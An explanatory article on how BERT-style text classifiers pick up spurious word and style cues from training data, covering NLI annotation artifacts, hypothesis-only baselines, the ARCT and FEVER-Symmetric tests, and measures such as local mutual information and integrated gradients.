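# How BERT-style encoder models handle spurious word and style cues, and how large language models compare

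## What is a BERT-style encoder, and what is a spurious cue?

BERT is a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). A small added layer can then use these vectors to assign the text a label, such as "positive" or "spam". Four researchers at Google released BERT in 2018, and for about four years it and its close relatives were the usual way to build a text classifier. The name stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. A transformer is the kind of network that nearly all language models now use.

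A classifier of this sort learns from labelled examples, and it can predict the right label from a feature that doesn't make the label correct. For example, a certain word may appear mostly in positive reviews, or the people who write negative ones may tend to write more formally. Such a feature is called a spurious cue. Relying on it leads to errors when new texts stop resembling the training texts.

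### How BERT classifies a text

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. The input can contain two texts, with a separator token between them. Each token's initial vector is the sum of three vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second text. The input always begins with an extra token called CLS, short for classification, which doesn't represent any word.

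The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector by mixing in information from the other tokens. The network computes a weight for each pair of tokens, and the higher the weight, the more one token contributes to the other's new vector. In "the bank raised its rates", information from "rates" can move the vector for "bank" towards the financial sense. BERT can use "rates" even though it comes after "bank", because its attention runs in both directions. In OpenAI's GPT, a transformer from the same year, a token could attend only to the tokens before it.

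Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no labels. It hides some of the tokens, and the network learns to predict them from the words on either side. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. They replaced 80% of those with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They didn't mask every selected token because the mask token never appears in a real task, and they wanted to reduce that mismatch. The network also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the source or came from a different document. The pretraining text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, about 16GB in total.

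BERT comes in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters (or weights), which are the numbers adjusted during training. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. A year after BERT, *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model of the same name that keeps BERT's architecture but changes the training. The team dropped the exercise with the two passages, masked different tokens each time the model saw a text, trained for longer, and used over 160GB of text, ten times as much as BERT.

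The second stage, fine-tuning, makes the pretrained network into a classifier for one task. By the last layer the CLS vector has drawn on the whole text, so it can serve as a summary. Call it C, a row of H numbers (768 in BERT-base). The developer adds a single linear layer, which is a table of weights W with one row for each of the K labels and H columns. Multiplying the two gives one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

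p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

For a task with three labels, W adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the existing 110 million. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them to raise the log-probability of the correct label on the training examples. This takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues report that each of their results needed at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

That objective measures only how well the model predicts the correct label, not why. Anything in the text that makes the correct label more probable will lower the training error, and a word that merely happens to occur with the label can do this as well as the evidence that determines the label.

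A large language model (LLM) is usually a transformer too, but it learns by predicting the next token, cannot attend to later tokens, and produces text. A user can therefore have it classify by prompting, which means putting instructions in its input without changing its weights. It is also far bigger. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token.

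The meaning of "LLM" has changed, which can confuse readers of older papers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, dates the term's present use to the rise of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, whereas Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, count BERT as an LLM. Encoders are still in use. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, cite 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025.

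### Natural language inference

Much of the research on cues concerns natural language inference (NLI). In this task, the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral).

For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to write hypotheses for photo captions. They gave the workers an example answer for each label, using the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

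| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may be puppies after a stick, or not. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

Their corpus, SNLI, has about 570,000 such pairs. A successor, MultiNLI (MNLI), follows the same procedure with a wider range of texts. BERT takes the premise and hypothesis as its two input texts, and K is 3.

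### What makes a cue spurious

A spurious cue is a feature of the text that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the correct answer. This definition combines two descriptions. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that people often use the term loosely, and describes the common intuition as features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) describes rules that work for most examples but not for all. A classifier that bases its decisions on a spurious cue shows cue reliance, also called shortcut learning.

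A lexical cue is the presence of particular words, or the overlap in words between two sentences. If most reviews that mention Spielberg are favourable, his name predicts a good rating even though it doesn't express an opinion of the film. In NLI, words such as "never" and "nobody" tend to occur with contradiction, partly because of the habits of the workers who wrote the sentence pairs. A large overlap in words tends to occur with entailment.

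A style cue is a feature of how a text is written, such as its formality or the author's manner. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses beer reviews as an example. Suppose professional critics write formally and give low ratings, while casual drinkers write informally and give high ones. Formality then predicts a low rating, so a model that relies on it is likely to mislabel a formal review full of praise.

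Only some spurious cues are irrelevant to the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish these from the rest using two probabilities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a text with both the feature and the label, replacing the feature with something else that fits would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with neither would produce the label. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency.

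Spielberg's name is low in both necessity and sufficiency, but the word "not" can be necessary to a label. For example, one premise describes a differential that compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow." The label is contradiction, but if "not" is blanked out, a reader can't tell what the label should be. The word is still far from sufficient, since plenty of sentences with "not" in them contradict nothing. Shared words can also be necessary without being sufficient. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but not if "teacher" replaces "actor" in only one of the sentences. Yet "The doctor paid the actor" uses the same content words and does not follow.

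The right behaviour therefore depends on the cue. A classifier should give the same answer whichever director a review names, but it should take "not" into account without deciding by that word alone. Most style cues, like the director's name, should not affect the answer, because a positive review is positive in any register. Taken strictly, the definition makes nearly every feature spurious, because context can overturn the effect of almost any word. Joshi and colleagues concede this and in practice treat spuriousness as a matter of degree.

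### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

The standard way to test a classifier is to split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then have the same joint distribution of texts X and labels Y, which Du and colleagues write as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y). In-distribution testing like this cannot expose a spurious cue, because the cue also predicts the label in the test data.

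Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with a toy dataset of pictures. Every star is at the top right or bottom left, every moon is at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. A network could sort the pictures by shape, position or number of white pixels. All three rules work on new pictures from the same source, so a perfect score there doesn't show which rule the network has learned. Testing that requires out-of-distribution data, where P_train and P_test differ. For example, if the stars appear in the moons' corners, the position rule fails.

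For text, the usual tool is a challenge set, a test set in which a known cue gives wrong answers. A challenge set for word overlap would contain sentence pairs that share all their words but have no entailment. Low scores need careful interpretation because the makers of the set must alter something else in the sentence to change the correct label while keeping the cue. Joshi and colleagues point out that a model may fail because of that alteration instead of the cue.

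### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 film reviews, half are positive and half are negative. Of the positive reviews, 90% are in slang and 10% are in archaic English. For the negative reviews, these proportions are reversed. A classifier could ignore content and label every slang review positive and every archaic one negative. The table shows how this classifier scores on three test sets that differ only in how style correlates with the label.

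| Test set | Positive, slang | Positive, archaic | Negative, slang | Negative, archaic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| Style at random | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Link reversed | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

The bottom row is a reversed test set. The cue gap is the score on a test set that keeps the cue minus the score on the reversed set, here 90 − 10 = 80 points. Zhou and colleagues use a similar difference as their main measure. A classifier that used only content would have a gap of zero.

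Worst-group accuracy measures the same failure with a single test set. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form a group for every combination of label and cue, and report the accuracy in the group with the lowest score. The reviews form four groups. The style rule gets all the reviews in two groups right and all those in the other two wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0 although its average accuracy is 90%. The 100 training reviews in the two failing groups are counterexamples, in which the cue points to the wrong label, and they are the only training reviews on which style and content give different answers.

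Groups of counterexamples can be very small. Sagawa and colleagues divide MNLI into six groups, by the three labels and by whether a negation word is present. The smallest group, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. On a test set with the same proportions, a classifier that got this entire group wrong would lose less than one point of average accuracy.

Real classifiers rarely go by style alone. Let a be a classifier's accuracy on reviews where style and label agree, and b its accuracy on counterexamples. If the reviews are otherwise alike, its score on a test set where the cue holds for a share q of the reviews is

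score = q·a + (1 − q)·b

With q = 0.9 on the ordinary set and 0.1 on the reversed one, the cue gap is 0.8 × (a − b). A classifier with a = 98% and b = 80% would score 96.2% and 81.8%, a gap of 14.4 points. Because the factor of 0.8 comes from the test sets, gaps from differently built datasets are not directly comparable. A small gap also doesn't prove that a classifier is good, since labeling texts by coin toss would give a gap of zero. Worst-group accuracy may be based on very few texts. With 50 reviews in a group, each error changes it by two points.

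### Typing errors and deliberate attacks

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) groups a range of failures under robustness, which it measures by performance on data from a different distribution than the training data. Reliance on spurious cues is one reason for such failures, and it is easily confused with two other weaknesses.

Sensitivity to typing noise is the simpler of these. A classifier that misses a complaint because the reviewer typed "awfull" has trouble with spelling, which it may have even if no cue in its training data correlated with a label. In a deliberate attack, an adversary searches for a small change, such as replacing a word with a synonym, that flips one particular model's output without changing what the text means to a human reader.

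Cue reliance can cause errors even when nobody has tampered with the input. A sincere, correctly spelled, glowing review in archaic English gets a negative label, and anyone who knew the training data could have predicted both the error and its direction. Cue reliance overlaps with vulnerability to attacks, since an adversary who knows the cue can exploit it, and Du and colleagues mention attacks through style. But protecting a model against one weakness doesn't necessarily help with the other. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) treats resistance to attacks and performance under a shift in the data as separate quantities. In its theoretical analysis, training a model on attacked inputs makes it rely more on a spurious feature under some conditions.

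## How do spurious cues get into training data, and how strong are they?

Most of the known cues in SNLI and MultiNLI come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Bowman and colleagues had about 2,500 workers write the hypotheses for SNLI. For each photo caption, a worker wrote one hypothesis to fit each label, without seeing the photo.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) kept this procedure for MultiNLI but took the premises from ten genres of English, including telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. A group of 387 workers wrote 433,000 pairs. Only five genres appear in the training data. The test data has a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the other five.

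For both SNLI and MultiNLI, four more people labelled each sentence pair in a sample. The majority label matched the writer's in 91% of the SNLI sample and 93% of the MultiNLI sample, so the labels are mostly right. The cues come from the kinds of sentences people tend to think of when asked to illustrate a label.

### Classifying without the premise

The correct label depends on the premise, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* using fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and two-word sequences.

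| Test set | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Accuracy fell by less than two points on genres missing from the training data. This suggests that the MultiNLI cues come more from the workers' habits than from the topics of the texts.

The team then ranked words by how strongly they were associated with each label. Entailed hypotheses tend to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses add details that the premise leaves open, with words like "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also contain "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because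 so many of the photos showed dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Every SNLI worker saw the same example of an entailment, "There are animals outdoors", which contains two of the words most typical of that label. The neutral example ended in "to catch a stick", and such statements of purpose are common in neutral hypotheses.

Length is also a cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have produced some entailments just by deleting words from the premise. Every word also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradiction hypotheses.

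No single word accounts for much of the 67%, because even the most predictive words are fairly rare. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, found that 99.7% of SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions, as are 77.1% of those in MultiNLI. But many weak and rare cues add up. When they gave a classifier only the single words that appeared with one label more than half the time, it scored 60.2% on SNLI. Patterns of up to three words raised this to 64.4%.

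Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that could read the premise used these cues. They split each test set into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. The best of three pre-BERT models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The cues may not explain the whole gap, because the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons. The model must also have used the premise, since it labelled 72.7% of the hard pairs correctly.

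### Ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a pre-BERT neural network. In two of the datasets, people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. In five, people only judged existing pairs. The other three are "recast", meaning a program converted data from another task into premises and hypotheses. The table gives accuracy on the test set, except for MultiNLI, which uses the matched development set.

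| Dataset | How its makers built it | Pairs | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written for a label | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | written for a label | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
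| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, and on SPR it beat the best published result for any model. The gain was by far the largest on SNLI, which fits the idea that cues arise when people write hypotheses to match a given label.

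The four datasets without a gain are also the four smallest, so the model may have had too few examples to learn their cues. There is some evidence for this on SICK. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on SICK. They measured the chance that it ranks a random example of a label above a random example of the other labels, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.625, so SICK hypotheses do contain some cues to the label. On JOCI, the same classifier scored 0.508, close to guessing, and one trained on MultiNLI scored 0.459, so MultiNLI's cues were slightly misleading there.

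A gain doesn't always come from a spurious cue. Many SPR hypotheses have the form "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge from general knowledge. In FN+, however, bad grammar is a cue. Its creators replaced words in sentences automatically, and bad replacements produced both ungrammatical hypotheses and the label "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of 50 hypotheses the model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

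Spurious cues also occur outside inference datasets, for example in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same label. Workers had made false claims by altering true ones, often with a phrase like "did not" or "failed to". General knowledge seems to have contributed little, since replacing pretrained word vectors with random ones in a simpler network only lowered claim-only accuracy from 57.3% to 54.1%.

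Researchers still use hypothesis-only baselines. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes one built on ELECTRA, a later BERT-style encoder.

### Measuring the strength of a cue

The obvious measure of how well a word w predicts a label l is p(l | w), the share of the word's occurrences that have that label. Its weakness is that a word that occurs once always scores 100%. Schuster and colleagues therefore use local mutual information (LMI), which also takes frequency into account:

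LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(l) is the label's overall share, and p(w, l) is the number of times the word occurs with the label, divided by the total number of word occurrences in the dataset. The logarithm is zero if the word is unrelated to the label, and grows as the word's occurrences become more concentrated in that label.

Suppose a dataset has a million word occurrences and three equally common labels. One word occurs 1,000 times, 800 of them in contradictions, so its local mutual information (LMI) with that label is 0.0008 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.333), or about 0.0007. Another word occurs 10 times, always in contradictions, so its LMI is 0.00001 × log 3, or about 0.00001. The first word predicts the label less reliably, but it can help a classifier on far more examples.

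LMI can also rank phrases. In FEVER, 50% of claims containing "to be" are refuted, compared with 88% of those containing "unable to", but "to be" has the higher LMI because it is much more common. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) ranked the words of whole training sets by LMI and found mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation at the top.

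In some tasks, a model chooses between two options instead of assigning a label. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied one in which the model is given a claim and a reason and must pick which of two assumptions makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

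A cue helps here only if it appears in one option and not in the other. For a cue k in a dataset of n examples, Niven and Kao define three quantities:

- Applicability: α = the number of examples in which k appears in exactly one option
- Productivity: π = the share of those α examples in which the option with k is correct
- Coverage: ξ = α / n

The strongest single-word cue they found was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64. Someone who always picked the option with "not", and tossed a coin when the word didn't separate the options, would expect to score

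ξ · π + (1 − ξ) · 0.5 = 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 57%

These figures are for the whole dataset, and the splits differ a lot. In the training data, productivity is 0.65 and coverage is 0.66, so the rule scores about 60%. In the test data, coverage is higher (0.77), but productivity is only 0.52, and the rule's score drops to 51.5%. BERT's best run scored 77% on the same test data, so "not" can only be part of the explanation.

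### Which correlations are spurious?

A word can score highly on all these measures even if a good classifier should use it. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish such words from spurious cues.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They hold that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. With two labels, this means p(y | x) should be 0.5 for every word x. In their example, "amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but it can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader works out the sentiment from how the words combine.

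They also model how biased collection produces such correlations. Imagine a pool of texts in which "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. A person draws texts from the pool, and whenever a negative one contains "amazing", discards it with probability r and draws again. For every positive text with the word, 1 − r negative ones now remain, so

p(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − r)

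With r = 0.5, the share of positive texts rises from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring it back down. It only makes the bias easier to detect, as their test for it shows:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

In this formula, p̂ is the observed share of a word's n occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 in SNLI. If 40% of a word's occurrences have one label, z is 1.4 for 100 occurrences and 14 for 10,000. In SNLI, the test flags a very large number of words, including function words such as "for" and "to", which appear with the neutral label more often than expected.

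Some words, however, are real evidence for a label. A reviewer who calls a film "awful" probably disliked it, so a classifier that ignored the word would perform worse. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had already distinguished such words from spurious ones. They call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. "Wonderful" and "boring" meet this definition, but "Spielberg" does not. Two people who sorted words this way, for reviews and for toxic comments, agreed on 96% of them, so the distinction is less subjective than it may sound, at least for these tasks.

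*Informativeness and Invariance* replies to Gardner and colleagues with the example "the pizza was amazing". Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive label in a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might well dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. The correlation between "pizza" and a positive label is therefore much more likely to fail on new data.

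The paper also shows how rarely real text could meet the strict standard. Suppose that 90% of positive sentences say something like "was great" and 10% say "wasn't terrible", while 90% of negative ones say "was terrible" and 10% say "wasn't great". Then "great" predicts a positive label 90% of the time, even with no flaw in how the data was collected. Lowering that to 50% would require half of all sentences to be negated. Even then, "great" and "not" would still affect the meaning of every sentence they appear in. The paper concludes that statistics alone can't identify the harmful correlations, and that doing so requires knowledge of the task.

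In NLI, "not" can be necessary to a label, but Joshi and colleagues also point out that crowd workers' habit of negating the premise strengthens the correlation between "not" and contradiction. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words don't correlate with contradiction in text produced under more natural conditions, so "not" reveals less about the label there than it does in SNLI.

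Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that even meeting the strict standard wouldn't be enough. They give a tiny training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears equally often under both labels, but a model could memorise the pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would move the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn from. They also think that models need defaults for when the context doesn't settle the matter, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift.

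Part of the disagreement is about what a dataset is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately. Their standard is for tests of whether a machine understands language, and any word that gives away the label makes such a test easier to pass without understanding. The standard is too broad for predicting where a classifier will fail, because it treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike when only "pizza" is likely to mislead the classifier.

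## How much of BERT's accuracy came from single words?

A classifier doesn't necessarily rely on a cue that appears in its training data. Niven and Kao's study of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) is the best-known attempt to measure how much BERT relied on such cues.

In this task from the previous section, a model must choose the warrant, the assumption that makes a reason support a claim (as in the example about Google). Each wrong warrant was written to make the reason support the opposite claim. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, found that its neural models did little better than guessing. In a later competition, only one system scored above 60%.

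Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT-large on the 1,210 training items. The model took the claim and reason as its first input text and one of the two warrants as its second. It scored each warrant separately, and softmax turned the two scores into probabilities. Because fine-tuning BERT on so few examples is unstable, they ran it with 20 random seeds. In five runs, the model failed to learn the task. The median run scored 71.2% on the test set and the best scored 77.0%, 2.8 points below the 79.8% average of people without training in the task.

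They found this suspicious because BERT had no obvious source for the knowledge the task requires, such as how redirecting users relates to monopoly. They therefore retrained BERT with parts of the argument missing.

| Input to BERT-large | Median run | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |
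| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |

A model needs both the claim and the reason to work out which warrant completes the argument, so a score well above 50% without them points to cues. BERT scored 71% with the warrants alone. Niven and Kao added the four points gained from the reason and the two gained from the claim, for a total of 77%. They concluded that cues explain the "entirety" of BERT's performance.

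The sum is weak evidence for this. It adds up differences between the best runs of separately trained models, and those gains might not combine in another model. The same calculation with the median runs gives 67.5 − 10.1 − 17.2 = 40.2%, which is worse than guessing.

### What partial input can and can't show

More generally, the success of a model trained only on warrants or hypotheses shows that those inputs contain usable cues, but a separate model trained on the full input may have learned something else.

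In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this with RoBERTa. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting classifier had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, one hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, and the new one puts her on an ox in the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. Because the hypothesis stays the same, any cue in it still points to the old label.

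RoBERTa labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples correctly, compared with 16% for the word-counting classifier. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise in most cases. But it scored 91% on the ordinary test set, so cues may still have caused some of its errors on the edited examples. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, on examples edited from neutral to entailment.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues automated a test of whether a model uses the premise. They took examples that the model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. The new pair is almost always neutral, so the model should change its answer. On MultiNLI, BERT-base did so 74.6% of the time and BERT-large 64.3%. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset, both models changed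 their answers almost every time.

Accuracy on partial input is also a poor guide to whether a model responds to the swap. On some reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models did very well, yet models with the full input nearly always responded to the swap. However, a model that relies on word overlap would pass this test, because random sentence pairs share few words.

A low partial-input score can mislead too. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes SNLI examples that a model got wrong when given only the hypothesis but right when also given the last noun of the premise. In one, the premise is that a boy smiles at the camera and the hypothesis is that he is crying. The training data has similar contradictions with "camera" in the premise and "crying" in the hypothesis, a cue that can't be detected from either sentence alone.

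### Reversing the cues

Niven and Kao's second test is more convincing because the model is given the whole argument. They added a copy of every item with the claim negated, so that the correct warrant becomes the wrong one.

| | Original | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google isn't a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
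| Correct warrant | Rival search engines don't send users to Google | Rival search engines all send users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Rival search engines all send users to Google | Rival search engines don't send users to Google |

A classifier that looks only at the warrants will choose the same one for an original item and its mirrored version, where the claim is reversed and the other warrant is correct. It will get exactly one of the two right, so it must score 50% on the combined test set, whatever cues it uses. After training on the original items, BERT had a median score of 50.5% on this set and a best score of 53.3%. If a run still got 71% of the original items right, a combined score of 50.5% would mean it got about 30% of the mirrored ones right. BERT seems to have mostly kept its choice of warrant when the claim was reversed, which it would not have done if it were following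 the argument.

This supports the view that cues explain nearly all of BERT's success on ARCT, but those cues weren't all single words. As the previous section showed, always choosing the warrant with "not" would barely beat guessing on the original test set. Niven and Kao found that, on the items easiest for BERT, it relied on "not" less than simpler models did, so it had learned when other cues were more useful. Adding mirrored items to the training data raised accuracy above chance, which they attribute to cues in combinations of claims and warrants. They had avoided these cues in their main test by using different combinations in the training and test data.

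The result also depends on how little data BERT had to learn from. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested pretrained models on ARCT without fine-tuning, by checking which version of an argument each model assigned a higher probability. BERT-large scored 47.7% on the original data and 51.7% on a version with the cues balanced, so pretraining alone gave it no usable skill at this task. RoBERTa-large did slightly better, at 54.3% and 59.9%.

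Current models score much higher on ARCT. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.91 for the LLM Llama-3.3-70b, which was given the instructions and four examples. (F1 is related to accuracy but accounts for missed cases and false alarms for each label.) *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.7% accuracy for the much smaller Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning. Both papers cite the original dataset as their source. A fine-tuned model can learn that dataset's cues just as BERT did, so only a mirrored test would show how much of the 91.7% depends on them.

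### Fact-checking with the evidence reversed

Schuster and colleagues built a similar test for FEVER, the fact-checking dataset on which BERT scored 61.7% using only the claims. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact. Matching each claim with the other pair's evidence gives two more pairs.

| Claim | Evidence describes Tim Roth as | Label |
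|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | English | supports |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | American | supports |
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | American | refutes |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | English | refutes |

Every claim in FEVER-Symmetric appears once with each label, so its wording alone can't predict the label. The full set contains 956 pairs derived from 239 originals. Two people labelled a sample and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

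BERT scored 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims in FEVER's development set, but 58.3% on the newly generated pairs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a similar drop for a separately trained BERT-base, from 85.6% to 55.1%.

The evidence must have affected many of BERT's answers, because BERT did considerably better than a classifier that looked only at claims could have. Three of the four pairs in each group are new, and a claim-only classifier that was right about the original pair would get exactly one of the other three right, or 33%. Results for RoBERTa in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) also suggest that the model relied partly on the claim alone and partly on the evidence. When RoBERTa had to separate only supported from refuted claims, it scored 79.1% from the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence.

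Schuster and colleagues took their original pairs from those that another system, NSMN, had classified correctly. This makes NSMN's own drop, from 81.8% to 58.7%, harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain why BERT fell by a similar amount.

### Which words influenced the output?

Another approach is to measure how much each word contributes to a prediction, which Du and colleagues, who ranked training words by local mutual information (LMI), did using integrated gradients. This method starts from an input in which every word's vector is all zeros and moves to the real vectors in 50 equal steps. At each step, it measures how much a small change in a word's vector would change the probability of the correct label. The word's contribution is the average of these values multiplied by the total change in its vector.

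They then checked whether the most influential words were among the top 5% by LMI, which they call the head of the distribution.

| Training examples with a head word | MultiNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| as the most influential word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| among the top two | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| among the top three | 66.0% | 31.4% |

Du and colleagues interpret this as a strong preference for cue words, but the percentages are hard to judge without a baseline. The head consists largely of function words and punctuation, which make up much of any text, so even a word picked at random would often come from it.

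The most influential word was also usually in the part of the input that crowd workers had written. In MultiNLI, it was in the hypothesis for 76% to 96% of examples, depending on the label. In FEVER, it was in the claim for 84% to more than 99% of examples.

Both findings are limited because Du and colleagues applied integrated gradients only to an extra network they put on top of BERT. That network's inputs were BERT's output vectors, which already mix in information from other words. A high score for "not" may therefore partly reflect information from the premise.

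The team also studied which examples a model learns first. They gave each MultiNLI training example a cue score. The score depended on whether the example's most influential words were in the head and whether the word contributions after the first pass through the data resembled the final ones. They then trained a model on the higher-scoring half first, then on the other half. Validation accuracy rose during the first half and fell during the second. They infer that when the data is shuffled, as in ordinary training, a model learns the examples with strong cues first.

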